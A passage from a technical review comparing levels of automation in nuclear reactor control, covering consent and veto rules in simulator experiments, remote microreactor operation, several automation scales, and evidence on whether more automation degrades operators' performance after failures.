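The differences in average response time and temporal demand are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. The differences in overall workload and in the share of gauge drops acknowledged are not statistically significant.

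Part of the time saved under the veto rule may be the time it takes to approve, since correct proposals needed no response. Reading a prompt and pressing a button could easily take a second, and the veto rule saved only 1.41 seconds on a checking step.

The gauges offer a better test because they needed the same tap under both rules. Participants tapped 2.43 seconds sooner under the veto rule, which suggests that they had more attention to spare. However, participants can't tap a gauge while approving a step, so the act of approval may explain some of this difference too. The evidence is also weaker than for the average response time, because Schreck and colleagues found the gauge difference significant but Watkins and colleagues, using the same data, did not.

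The saving over the 17 checking steps and four response steps is about 31 seconds (17 × 1.41 + 4 × 1.76). That hardly matters in a plant start-up that takes hours. It could matter in a fast-moving fault, but protection systems normally handle those.

Time pressure may have increased because participants had to keep track of how long they had left to override the automation, as Watkins and colleagues suggest. If so, a longer veto window might relieve the pressure, but the researchers used a fixed window and did not report its length. Both ratings were low on a scale of 100, so the veto rule made an undemanding task feel somewhat more hurried.

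Participants also rated their workload during the run, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the effect of the rule depended on the kind of step. Under the veto rule, the average rating rose from 1.41 to 1.76 for checking and from 1.24 to 1.62 for response steps, but fell slightly for detection, from 1.59 to 1.51. Watkins and colleagues report two results for the test of this pattern, F = 8.14 in the text and F = 1.23 in the table, and Schreck and colleagues' table repeats the lower one. The value in the text is the right one, because it matches the reported effect size of 0.18. With 2 and 72 degrees of freedom, the effect size is 2F / (2F + 72), which is 0.18 for the value in the text and 0.03 for the value in the table. The pattern is therefore statistically significant, although every average was below 2.

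Brain and heart recordings also suggested that the veto rule required more mental effort. Slow brain activity called theta waves increased more from its resting level under the veto rule than under the consent rule, and the variation in time between heartbeats increased less. Researchers commonly read both as signs of greater mental effort. But Watkins and colleagues warn that movement, posture and speech can also affect such recordings, and participants probably moved different amounts under the two rules because consent involved more button presses. A third measure, the oxygen level in the front of the brain, showed no effect of the rule.

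Trust did not differ significantly between the rules. Average scores were in the mid-50s on a questionnaire scored from 12 to 84, and Watkins and colleagues concluded that participants trusted the automation too little for its reliability. That is hard to establish from the questionnaire, because no score corresponds to the automation being right 92 per cent of the time. One of the 12 items is "I am familiar with the system", which first-time users would naturally rate low.

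Workload appeared lower under both rules than without automation. In an earlier experiment at the same facility, 71 students followed a similar procedure without automation and rated their workload at 31 on average, compared with 22 and 25 here. But that experiment also used paper procedures and a crew of three. Ratings for the effort of listening to speech fell from about 70 without automation to between 10 and 15 with it, which Lin and colleagues attribute to working alone. The automation may therefore explain only part of the reduction in workload.

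### Whether participants caught the errors

Faster responses are an improvement only if participants were still checking the proposals, since someone who has stopped checking also responds quickly. The share of wrong proposals that participants rejected under each rule would therefore be the most useful result, but Watkins and colleagues reported only response times for the procedure steps. They mention reduced accuracy and poorer situation awareness as possible drawbacks of more automation, but they did not compare either between the two rules on these steps.

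The experiment was large enough to detect a big difference in vigilance. With 45 participants and two errors per run, there were up to 90 wrong proposals under each rule. If participants rejected 70 per cent of them under the consent rule and 35 per cent under the veto rule, about 30 wrong proposals per rule would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent would require about 350 per rule. These figures are optimistic because they treat every response as independent, although each person supplies two under each rule.

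Even a full count of rejections would have been weak evidence of how well participants could stop a wrong action. Both errors occurred in checking steps, where the automation misreported the state of something. It made no errors in the response steps, where a mistake could mean opening the wrong valve, so participants never had to stop the kind of mistake a veto is meant to prevent.

Using students is a smaller problem for the workload results than for the vigilance results. Lin and colleagues compared the 71 students with 30 expert operators and found similar average workload ratings, 31 for the students and 28 for the experts, although the students used touchscreens and the experts used a conventional control panel. The similarity supports using students to study workload in simple procedural tasks, but it doesn't show that students and experts would spot the same errors. An experienced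 operator might recognise an implausible reading at once, but might also have become complacent about the automation.

### Load-following with approval only

In Experiment 7, Watkins and colleagues tested 31 other students on a longer procedure. Their overview of methods describes the experiment as varying the level of automation, but the detailed design used consent throughout and varied how precisely the automation pointed to the relevant control. The automation drew a box around the control itself in the easier run and a larger box around a group of controls in the harder run.

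The procedure kept the 25 steps of Experiment 6 and added 20 for load-following, adjusting a plant's output as demand for electricity changes. The automation proposed a rate of change, and the participant authorised it if it was below 50 megawatts per minute and rejected it otherwise. Six of the 45 proposals in each run were wrong, including one in a response step.

Experiment 7 did not apply consent consistently. In the four response steps, the automation completed the action if the participant had not done so within 10 seconds of acknowledging the task. This is in effect a veto rule, so the results for these steps are not good evidence about consent.

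Making the controls harder to find raised the average rating of mental demand from 24 to 31 but left overall workload at 17. It had no significant effect on accuracy, response time or trust. Watkins and colleagues accept that this was a weak way to increase workload. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how busy operators treat requests for approval, the case where the choice of rule matters most.

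The results offer some evidence that participants were not simply approving everything. In the easier run, they handled 95.7 per cent of the 17 checking steps correctly, making an average of 0.72 mistakes each. Two of the proposals in these steps were wrong. Even if every mistake was a failure to reject one of them, participants rejected an average of 1.28 of the two, or 64 per cent. The same calculation gives a minimum of 41 per cent for checking in the harder run, and minimums of 84 per cent and 62 per cent for load-following in the easier and harder runs. The true rates were probably higher, because some of the mistakes may have been rejections of correct proposals.

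These rates are encouraging for consent, but they come from a single session in which more than one proposal in eight was wrong and participants knew that the automation made mistakes. Participants could also reject a wrong load-following proposal just by comparing a value with 50, without making any judgment about the plant.

Watkins and colleagues highlight that participants depended on the automation much more in checking steps (about 94 per cent) than in detection steps (47 per cent). The two figures measure different things. For checking, the researchers added correct rejections to correct approvals, so a participant who rejected both wrong proposals and accepted all the others would score 100 per cent for dependence. For detection, they counted only correct responses made through the procedure screen. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people depend on automation more for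 one kind of task than for another.

The gauge results are more informative. Participants acknowledged only 58 per cent of the gauge drops in Experiment 7 and missed at least a third in both experiments, although they rated their workload as low. A veto protects the plant only if the operator notices the announcement in time. A message on the procedure screen is probably harder to miss than one falling gauge among 12, but these results are a reason not to assume that operators with little to do will see everything.

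Response times in the two experiments also depended heavily on interface details. Checking under consent took about 6 seconds in Experiment 6 and 17 seconds in Experiment 7. In Experiment 7, the automation gave its evaluation 10 seconds after the participant acknowledged the task, and many participants may have waited for it. If so, the delay had a much larger effect than the 1.4-second difference between consent and veto.

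### Consent and high automation in steam generator control

In a separate experiment, reported in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several designs for controlling a steam generator. They started from a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. The ladder includes the operator's mental work, such as diagnosing a fault, and what the operator knows after each step. They used these activities and states of knowledge to divide the ladder into levels of automation, and then defined degrees of automation for control tasks.

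In a simulation, the designs that Yang and colleagues call "consensual operation" (D7) and "high automation" (D8) had the best combined effectiveness. A team that cares mostly about speed might rank the two differently from one that cares mostly about catching errors, because the combined result depends on how each measure is weighted. The name "high automation" also does not specify whether the operator has a veto, so this comparison may differ from the one in Experiment 6.

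Still, both sets of results show that a design can ask for approval without being worse overall. Yang and colleagues found consensual operation among the best designs, and in Experiment 6 consent was slower but put participants under less time pressure. Neither experiment supports the assumption that each further step towards automation improves the operator's job. Similarly, Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits for a type of computer-based procedure that displayed plant indicators but left the controls outside the procedure.

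More comparisons may follow. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as advanced reactors approach deployment. A shared testbed could let researchers run the same fault under approval and under veto. The trials could settle the choice between them only if they included wrong actions as well as wrong readings, and counted how many the operators stopped.

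## Where responsibility passes from operator to machine

In the simulator experiments, each participant followed one procedure at one plant, but a crew running small modular reactors, which are built from factory-made units, may have to look after several reactors at once. Choi and Kim report that the NRC has approved a crew of three to run up to twelve NuScale units from a single control room. A request for approval from one unit may then arrive while the operators are busy with another. Designers have to specify what the machine does if nobody answers and who has to make the reactor safe if the machine fails.

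### Fewer people, further away

Microreactors would have even fewer operators. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020) describes reactors that produce less than 10 megawatts of heat, which a factory could assemble, fuel and ship to a remote settlement or military base. Many of the designs would have few or no staff on site, and one crew might supervise several reactors from elsewhere.

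The main motive is cost. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, 2025) explains that posting highly trained people to a mine or an isolated community would make a small reactor there too expensive. Wood, Upadhyaya and Floyd (2017) also wrote that the long-term viability of such plants depends on large cuts in operating and maintenance costs.

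Passive safety features make smaller crews plausible. Choi and Kim cite SMART, a Korean design that can remove the heat left after a shutdown for 72 hours without operator action. But people can disable a passive system long before anyone needs it. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of maintenance workers leaving a bypass valve closed, which could impair natural circulation.

An operator's distance from the reactor is separate from its level of automation. Someone who opens a valve by remote command from another city is still operating it manually. Oncken and colleagues therefore classify remote operation by what the distant operator can control:

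- **Class 1:** nothing, because the operator only monitors the plant
- **Class 2:** whatever a list of permitted commands allows
- **Class 3:** equipment that doesn't matter to safety
- **Class 4:** safety-significant systems
- **Class 5:** safety-related systems, the most strictly regulated group

US plants already use Class 1. Oncken and colleagues think Classes 2 and 3 may be practical, but that US security rules probably make Classes 4 and 5 infeasible. If so, a remote operator could do little more than send permitted commands to an unstaffed reactor in an emergency, and the rest of the response would depend on equipment or physical processes at the site. Hallinan, in *Towards Semi-Autonomous, Highly Automated, and Remotely Operated (SAHARO) Nuclear Reactors*, found little precedent for licensing such arrangements.

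Agarwal (2023), in *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, complained that the NRC's guidelines implicitly limit automation, particularly for remote and off-grid reactors. The criticism is only partly fair, because the guidelines aren't binding and their Level 5 lets a system run entirely on its own. But operators are still expected to monitor a Level 5 system and back it up, which is difficult if nobody works at the site.

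### Six levels for a whole reactor

Agarwal and other researchers, led by Anthony Alberti, published an alternative scale in 2023. The table paraphrases the summary in *Levels of Digitization, Digitalization, and Automation for Advanced Reactors* (Boring, Ulrich and Lew, 2023). The examples, which use the water supply to a steam generator, are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
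|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | The operator controls the plant by hand | An operator keeps adjusting the feedwater valve |
| 1. Operator assistance | The operator sets the state of a component, and automation maintains it | An operator sets a pump's speed, and a controller holds it |
| 2. Automation by consent | The operator sets the best condition for a system, and automation maintains it under supervision | An operator sets the water level, and a controller works the valves and pumps |
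| 3. Automation by exception | Automation handles immediate control and short-term decisions in limited conditions, with the operator's approval and the operator as fallback | At steady power, a program starts the standby pump with approval, and the operator takes over if the program fails |
| 4. High automation | Automation does this in a wider range of conditions, with some operator fallback | A program also manages start-up and deals with most failures itself |
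| 5. Full automation | Automation does this in all conditions, and the operator monitors remotely | A program runs the plant while an operator watches from another site |

Readers who know the NRC's terms may misunderstand the names of levels 2 and 3. At level 2, "automation by consent", the operator sets a target, and the machine then makes its adjustments without requesting approval. The summary mentions approval only at level 3, "automation by exception".

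The scale is also too coarse to distinguish kinds of computer-based procedure. According to Choi and Kim, Alberti and colleagues put these systems at level 1, although some only display text and others can start pumps.

### Fallback in cars and reactors

The six reactor levels resemble those for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 0, the driver does all the driving. At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, it does so without needing anyone to be ready, and at level 5 it can drive in all conditions.

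In driving automation, fallback responsibility passes from the person to the machine between level 3 and level 4. A table of roles in *Level of Driving Automation* lists the person's duties at level 3, including responding to a request to intervene and deciding how to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. At level 4, *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains, nobody expects a user to respond.

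Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the design relies on a person to respond, but they can look alike in operation. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision of the standard allows for some automated fallback at level 3 and some alerts to people in the car at level 4. A level 3 car might therefore stop by itself when its driver doesn't respond, and a level 4 car might alert a passenger.

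SAE also draws a line between levels 2 and 3. SAE Update (2021) calls systems at levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and those at levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". This line is based on who is driving, regardless of what happens after a failure. Boring and colleagues draw the same line on the reactor scale, with supported operation at levels 0 to 2 and automated operation at levels 3 to 5. But Choi and Kim report that Alberti and colleagues put their "tipping point" between levels 3 and 4, which is where SAE draws its line for fallback.

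On the reactor scale, the operator keeps some responsibility for fallback at level 4, so it passes to the machine less completely than on the driving scale. A reactor is also harder to bring to a safe state than a car, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If SMART's passive cooling works for its full 72 hours, physical processes provide the fallback for that time, after which people or machines may have to act. The driving scale has no equivalent, because it assigns fallback only to the driver or the driving system.

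### A scale for computer-based procedures

Choi and Kim developed a more detailed scale for computer-based procedures, which they expect to be central to operators' work in small modular reactors. They rate a procedure on three dimensions, each with four settings:

- **Information:** none, display only, embedded plant data, or diagnosis
- **Decision support:** none, alerts, advice, or a recommendation
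- **Action:** manual, by consent, by exception, or autonomous

These settings allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, from which Choi and Kim chose six as their levels.

| Level | Information | Decision support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Digitised paper procedure | Display only | None | Manual |
| 2. Cognitive-aiding procedure | Embedded plant data | Alerts | Manual |
| 3. Decision-aiding procedure | Embedded plant data | Recommendation | Manual |
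| 4. Procedure-based automation, consent | Diagnosis | Recommendation | By consent |
| 5. Procedure-based automation, exception | Diagnosis | Recommendation | By exception |
| 6. Autonomous procedure execution | Diagnosis | Internal to the software | Autonomous |

At level 4, the operator approves each block of actions, for example by pressing an "Execute" button. At level 5, the software announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time. At level 6, the software chooses, starts, carries out and ends procedures itself, while the operator monitors it and may intervene.

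The six levels leave out some plausible designs. The scale has no level that combines automated diagnosis with manual action, such as a program that diagnoses a failing pump and leaves the operator to start the standby pump. It also has no level for a program that carries out approved steps and leaves the diagnosis to the crew. Information and action both change between levels 3 and 4, so an experiment comparing those levels couldn't show which change affected the operators.

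Choi and Kim then specified which functions a procedure should have at each level. They count 22 functions, but their table lists 23, including trend graphs, hold points and a switch to paper backup. Ten are fully available at level 1, 14 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and all 23 at level 4. The three that become fully available only at level 4 are determining whether the conditions for entering a procedure hold, setting hold points, and operating equipment from the procedure. Choi and Kim consider real-time sharing of procedure status, which begins at level 3, close to essential when a crew runs several units.

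The table of functions is identical for levels 4 and 5, because a program that waits for approval can perform the same functions as one that acts unless vetoed. A designer who chose a level from this table alone would miss the difference in who has the final say.

Choi and Kim advise considering the level of automation separately for each type of procedure. They suggest higher levels for routine procedures, in which operators' attention tends to lapse, and lower levels for emergencies. Passive cooling strengthens the case for lower levels in emergencies, since a missed approval does less harm when the plant can safely wait. The experimental support is weaker, because the comparison of consent and veto by Schreck and colleagues, which Choi and Kim cite as favouring consent, did not show which rule is better for catching errors. Choi and Kim plan to test their own framework with operators in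 a simulator.

### Two different tipping points

Choi and Kim also put their tipping point between levels 3 and 4, but it marks a different change from the one on the Alberti scale. Their level 4 is the first at which the software carries out actions, which it does with the operator's approval.

Suppose a program recommends starting the standby feedwater pump and an operator starts it. The design crosses Choi and Kim's tipping point if the program can start the pump itself once the operator approves, even though the operator still has to respond if the pump seizes or the program crashes. It crosses the tipping point on the Alberti scale if the automation must handle such failures by finding another source of water or shutting the reactor down, without relying on the operator.

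A plant can automate either its procedures or its fallback first. In a conventional plant, operators may follow paper procedures and start pumps by hand, while the protection system trips the reactor if the water level falls too far. The protection system therefore provides part of the fallback, although the procedures aren't automated.

When software starts to act with an operator's approval, a reviewer needs evidence that operators check what they approve. When fallback passes to the machine, the reviewer needs evidence that the machine can reach and maintain a safe state without help, including after its own failures.

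Keeping people as the fallback does not guarantee safety. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people will still be able to intervene after a long time spent only monitoring a plant. If they can't, their responsibility is only formal. Bye thinks a fully autonomous plant might be acceptable where the worst accident would do little harm, perhaps underground at a remote site or on the moon, but expects that ordinary plants will still need human oversight.

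### Choi and Kim's comparison with older scales

Choi and Kim compare their framework with six earlier ones on seven requirements, including the distinction between consent and exception. They mark both the ten-level scale and the four-stage model as lacking it. This is a mistake by their own definitions, because level 5 of the ten-level scale requires approval and level 6 allows a veto. The 2000 paper that introduced the four-stage model includes both levels.

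Choi and Kim credit both the NRC's guidelines and the SAE levels with distinguishing approval from veto. The NRC has levels with matching names, but its operation by exception is not a veto rule. The SAE levels don't make the distinction at all. Choi and Kim therefore seem to have relied more on similar names or broadly similar ideas than on the rule they define.

Correcting these marks would not undermine Choi and Kim's conclusion that no earlier framework meets all seven requirements, since the ten-level scale, for example, is not specific to nuclear plants. A more serious problem is their claim that no earlier framework combines a nuclear focus, direct use for computer-based procedures and separate analysis of each stage of work. Their comparison covers the NRC's general five-level scale but omits its separate scale for computer-based procedures, which reviewers can apply function by function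 and which comes close to this combination.

### Judging the handover

A level of automation doesn't show how safely control passes between person and machine. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that high automation should depend on whether the risk of handing over control in either direction is acceptable. It cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, in which an incomplete switch of the control rods from automatic to manual led to excessive power within about 40 seconds.

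Mascherona and colleagues use five levels: manual control, decision support, shared control, supervisory control and full automation. Under shared control, the human and the machine can each hand control to the other, but the human is always the fallback. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the process while a person supervises constantly and steps in during an emergency or when the machine signals for intervention. They rule out full automation as impractical for nuclear plants.

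To apply the criterion, a design team first works out how a handover could go wrong. For example, the machine might alert the operator too late, or the operator might take over without understanding the state of the plant. The team then adopts established good practice, adds safety margins and, if necessary, calculates the probability of failure. In Britain, it also has to show that the effort and expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

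The criterion captures differences that levels of automation leave out. For example, two designs can both use supervisory control, but one may give the operator ten minutes' notice of a handover and the other ten seconds. However, the criterion sets no risk threshold, so a team still depends on the regulator's targets and on expert argument. Mascherona and colleagues left a real case study for later work and suggested automated reactor start-up as a subject.

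### Digital equipment and automatic equipment

Boring and colleagues distinguish digitization, digitalization and automation, and warn against treating every digital improvement as a step towards automation. Replacing a dial with the same reading on a screen is digitization. Adding a trend or colour-coded alarms is digitalization, because the computer provides something the dial did not. Automation means that a machine does some of the operator's monitoring or control.

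Digitization, digitalization and automation can be rated on separate scales, with levels from 0 to 4 for digitization, 0 to 3 for digitalization, and the Alberti scale for automation. A control room can therefore be fully digital and leave every decision to the crew. Automation also doesn't require digital equipment, since analogue circuits can trip a reactor automatically.

Choi and Kim's scale has no level for a design in which the operator reads a step on the screen and clicks a button beside it to start a pump. Boring and colleagues class such a button as digitization, because it only moves an existing control to the procedure screen. But Choi and Kim allow equipment control from the procedure only at level 4 and above, where the software carries out actions itself.

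The line between digitization and automation isn't always clear. Boring and colleagues count software that evaluates the logic of a procedure step as mainly digitization. But an operator would otherwise have to check whether the condition holds, and the four-stage model classifies this software check as automated analysis.

Boring and colleagues also offer a simpler grid, which rates detecting, understanding, deciding and acting separately as human, shared or automated. This lets a designer describe a system in which people and a machine share the monitoring but the machine controls the equipment.

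### How the scales line up

The table compares these scales with the NRC's five levels, using ≈ for an approximate match. The last column uses the grid's three categories, which a designer would apply to each task separately.

| NRC level | Alberti and colleagues | Choi and Kim | Mascherona and colleagues | Boring and colleagues' grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | 0 | 1 | 1 | Human |
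| 2. Shared operation | ≈ 1 | ≈ 2 and 3 | ≈ 2 and 3 | Shared |
| 3. Operation by consent | ≈ 2 | 4 | No clear match | ≈ Shared |
| 4. Operation by exception | ≈ 3 | ≈ 5 | ≈ 4 | ≈ Shared or automated |
| 5. Autonomous operation | ≈ 4 and 5 | ≈ 6 | ≈ 5 | ≈ Automated |

Choi and Kim write that their levels "map cleanly" onto existing ones, so nobody has to redefine regulatory terms. That holds for consent but not for exception, because only their framework treats exception as a veto rule. Level 3 of the Alberti scale is just as hard to place. It has "exception" in its name but requires approval, so it could also go beside the NRC's operation by consent.

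The matches in the last row are loose because the NRC's level 5 includes simple devices such as the automatic trip. *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)*, an NRC staff paper by Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues, calls a response to a fixed limit "automated" and reserves "autonomous" for systems that weigh many inputs and make decisions. It criticises the NRC's scale for using the two terms interchangeably. A program that ran a whole reactor in all conditions, as at level 5 of the Alberti scale, would need far more ability to weigh inputs and make decisions than the trip does.

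None of the NRC's levels marks the point where the machine replaces operators as the backup, since even level 5 can rely on operators for this. An applicant who wants a remote reactor to reach a safe state without operators would therefore have to specify this separately from the level.

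## Whether the levels predict operator performance

When a design relies on operators as the backup, its safety depends partly on how well they take over from the automation. Many researchers think that the degree of automation, which combines levels and stages, predicts this. They expect four changes as it rises:

- Routine performance improves while the automation works.
- The operators' workload falls.
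- Their situation awareness gets worse.
- Their performance gets worse when the automation fails.

Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. One of their examples is a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but its errors should also do more harm. In a control room, software that carries out a procedure should save the crew time on most days. If it suddenly stopped, that crew should cope less well than one whose software had only displayed the procedure.

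The prediction gives only the direction of the effect, so it doesn't specify how many seconds a crew would lose or whether the loss would grow steadily. The loss might stay negligible up to a fairly high degree of automation and then increase sharply, in which case a designer could automate up to that point without slowing the crew much. That possibility makes the prediction harder to refute, because an experiment that finds no loss may not have tested a high enough degree of automation.

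### The 2014 meta-analysis

Most of the evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which statistically combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. They then ranked the same conditions by result, and gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

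Suppose an experiment compares three versions of a procedure. Participants do significantly better with the most automated version than with either of the others, which don't differ significantly from each other. Of the three pairs, two follow the order of automation and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. If all three versions had differed significantly in the expected order, tau would be 1.

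The table shows the averages across experiments. Performance on a second task is another measure of workload, because people with less to do on the main task have more attention left for the second.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
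| Second task after the automation failed | 3 | 0 | Not tested |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All four parts of the prediction have the expected sign, but only the improvement in routine performance has strong support. The result for situation awareness is at the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result for workload ratings is weaker than reported, because a test statistic of −1.284 from 12 experiments gives a p-value of about 0.11, twice the reported figure. In two of the 12 experiments, workload increased strongly with automation.

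Tau measures how consistently results follow the order of automation, not how much they change. An experiment with only two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1. A statistically significant saving of half a second scores 1, while a loss of ten seconds scores 0 if the experiment was too small to establish it. A designer therefore can't judge from the averages whether an effect matters in practice. The team acknowledged that the method may also understate a real tendency, because small experiments often score zero.

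The most specific finding suggested that people cope much worse with a failure if they have not been choosing the actions themselves. Six experiments compared designs on either side of the boundary between helping people analyse a situation and helping them choose an action, and the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The team therefore advised designers to keep operators involved in decisions and actions if taking over manually was a serious concern.

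That advice is plausible, but the figure behind it comes from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. The other four did not measure performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. An independent group would need to repeat the result before a reactor designer could rely heavily on it.

The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the popular rule of thumb that a medium degree of automation is best. The team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without worse performance after a failure. A designer who chooses a medium degree may still be giving up some performance after a failure in return for some of the benefits.

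### Tests with procedures in reactor simulators

In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to know whether the same pattern would appear in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant's behaviour. They reanalysed two experiments from 2002 on automated procedures, one at a French simulator run by the utility EDF and one at Halden.

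In the French experiment, participants performed routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, the degree of automation had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The experiment was a weak test of these effects, however, because few people took part, they worked individually, and they did not have to use the computer-based procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in their closing table, but state on an earlier slide that most were engineers.

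*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the results of the Halden experiment, which was a better test. Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked under four degrees of procedure automation, one of them manual. For about half an hour, a crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing its 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut the block valve paired with it. The same fault returned twice, when a plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor trip brought the relief system into use again.

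| Measure | Change as automation increased | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | No, the opposite |
| Workload | No significant change | No support |
| Response time and task performance | No significant change | No support |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse (partial eta squared 0.41) | Yes, broadly |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse (partial eta squared 0.20) | Yes |

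Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after the analysis removes other known sources, such as differences between participants. For situation awareness, the slides list 0.30 beside the overall comparison of the four conditions, F(3, 63) = 2.68, but that F value gives only (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or 0.11. A footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 reply to Kaber shows that the 0.30 comes from a separate test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The evidence for a steady rise is therefore fairly strong, although the overall comparison is borderline (p = 0.05).

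In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the performance result under routine performance. In their 2020 paper, they presented it as performance after a failure and stated that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. The classification affects which part of the prediction the result applies to.

Wickens and colleagues objected that a stuck valve is a plant fault, not a failure of the automation. But this one also kept the software from moving to the next step, because the plant did not meet that step's conditions, so the crew did have to manage without the automation for a time. They never had to catch a wrong recommendation, which may be a harder test of whether they were still paying attention.

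### Whether situation awareness really improved

The surprising result depends on an unusual measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They would have preferred to measure what operators knew about the plant's changing state.

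They also suspect that the measure partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. It probably does, but that can't easily explain the improvement, because each crew worked under all four degrees of automation and brought the same general knowledge to each. Crews may have learned from one scenario to the next, but the researchers varied the order of the conditions to limit this. The timing of the measure is a more serious problem, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what was important even if it had been confused when the valve stuck.

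Operators with more automation seem to have better understood afterward which measurements had mattered. This is evidence against a general loss of understanding, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a sudden change sooner.

The licensed operators reported feeling less in touch with the procedure as the automation did more, although their measured performance did not get significantly worse. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings are a good reason to look for a problem, but they may also reflect a dislike of unfamiliar software. They support the prediction about how automation feels to operators better than the prediction about how well operators perform.

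The small sample is another concern. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between crews. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to Wickens and colleagues and kept their own sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the concern about large effects, but the analysis could still have missed a smaller one.

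Critics have since pointed out that every scenario included a stuck relief valve, so by the second one a crew might have been expecting it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in 2024 that many crews did not find the solution or apply it consistently, even when they had seen the fault before. The task therefore remained difficult, but crews who know that something will go wrong are still likely to be more alert than crews in a plant where nothing has failed for months.

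### Looking for operators who had lost touch

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides also describe a 2009 exploratory study at Halden that used far more automation than the procedure experiments. The automation took the plant from a cold start-up to 50 per cent power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when systems failed. The operators weren't used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so the study seemed likely to show the out-of-the-loop problem.

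The researchers searched for signs that operators had lost track of the plant's state, or fallen "out of the loop". They looked for unusually low scores on situation awareness and performance, and checked video recordings, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also pressed a button during the run whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. The search identified 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators appeared to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

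The study is useful evidence that high automation doesn't always leave trained operators helpless. But it didn't compare high automation with a lower degree, so it couldn't show whether more automation increases the risk. It also relied on experts to decide afterward what counted as being out of the loop.

### Six scenarios that would not stay in order

A prediction based on the degree of automation is useful only if people can agree which of two situations is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning found this surprisingly difficult when they reanalysed a 1998 experiment at Halden. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six realistic scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation and in complexity. The original researchers had deliberately let the level of automation vary with the crew's tasks, because they thought the two were inseparable in real work.

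That choice made the results hard to interpret, since a difference between two scenarios could come from the automation or from the events. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked for a technical basis for the classifications. For each scenario, they knew how many interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and programs were involved and how long these were active. They also had figures for "manual replacements", the work that operators did in place of the automation.

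The researchers combined these figures in many ways. One index added up the weighted activity of controllers, protections and programs, then subtracted the manual replacements. Others used durations instead of counts, or left out the manual work. None of the indices reproduced the experts' classifications, and the researchers could obtain almost any classification by changing the formula.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. In scenario A, automatic controllers act 40 times for a total of 10 minutes, and operators replace the automation five times. In scenario B, the controllers act 10 times for a total of 30 minutes, and operators replace the automation once. Scenario A is more automated by number of actions, and scenario B by duration. If each manual replacement cancels one automatic action, A scores 35 and B scores 9. If each cancels ten, A scores −10 and B scores 0, so B ranks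 as more automated even though the scenarios are the same.

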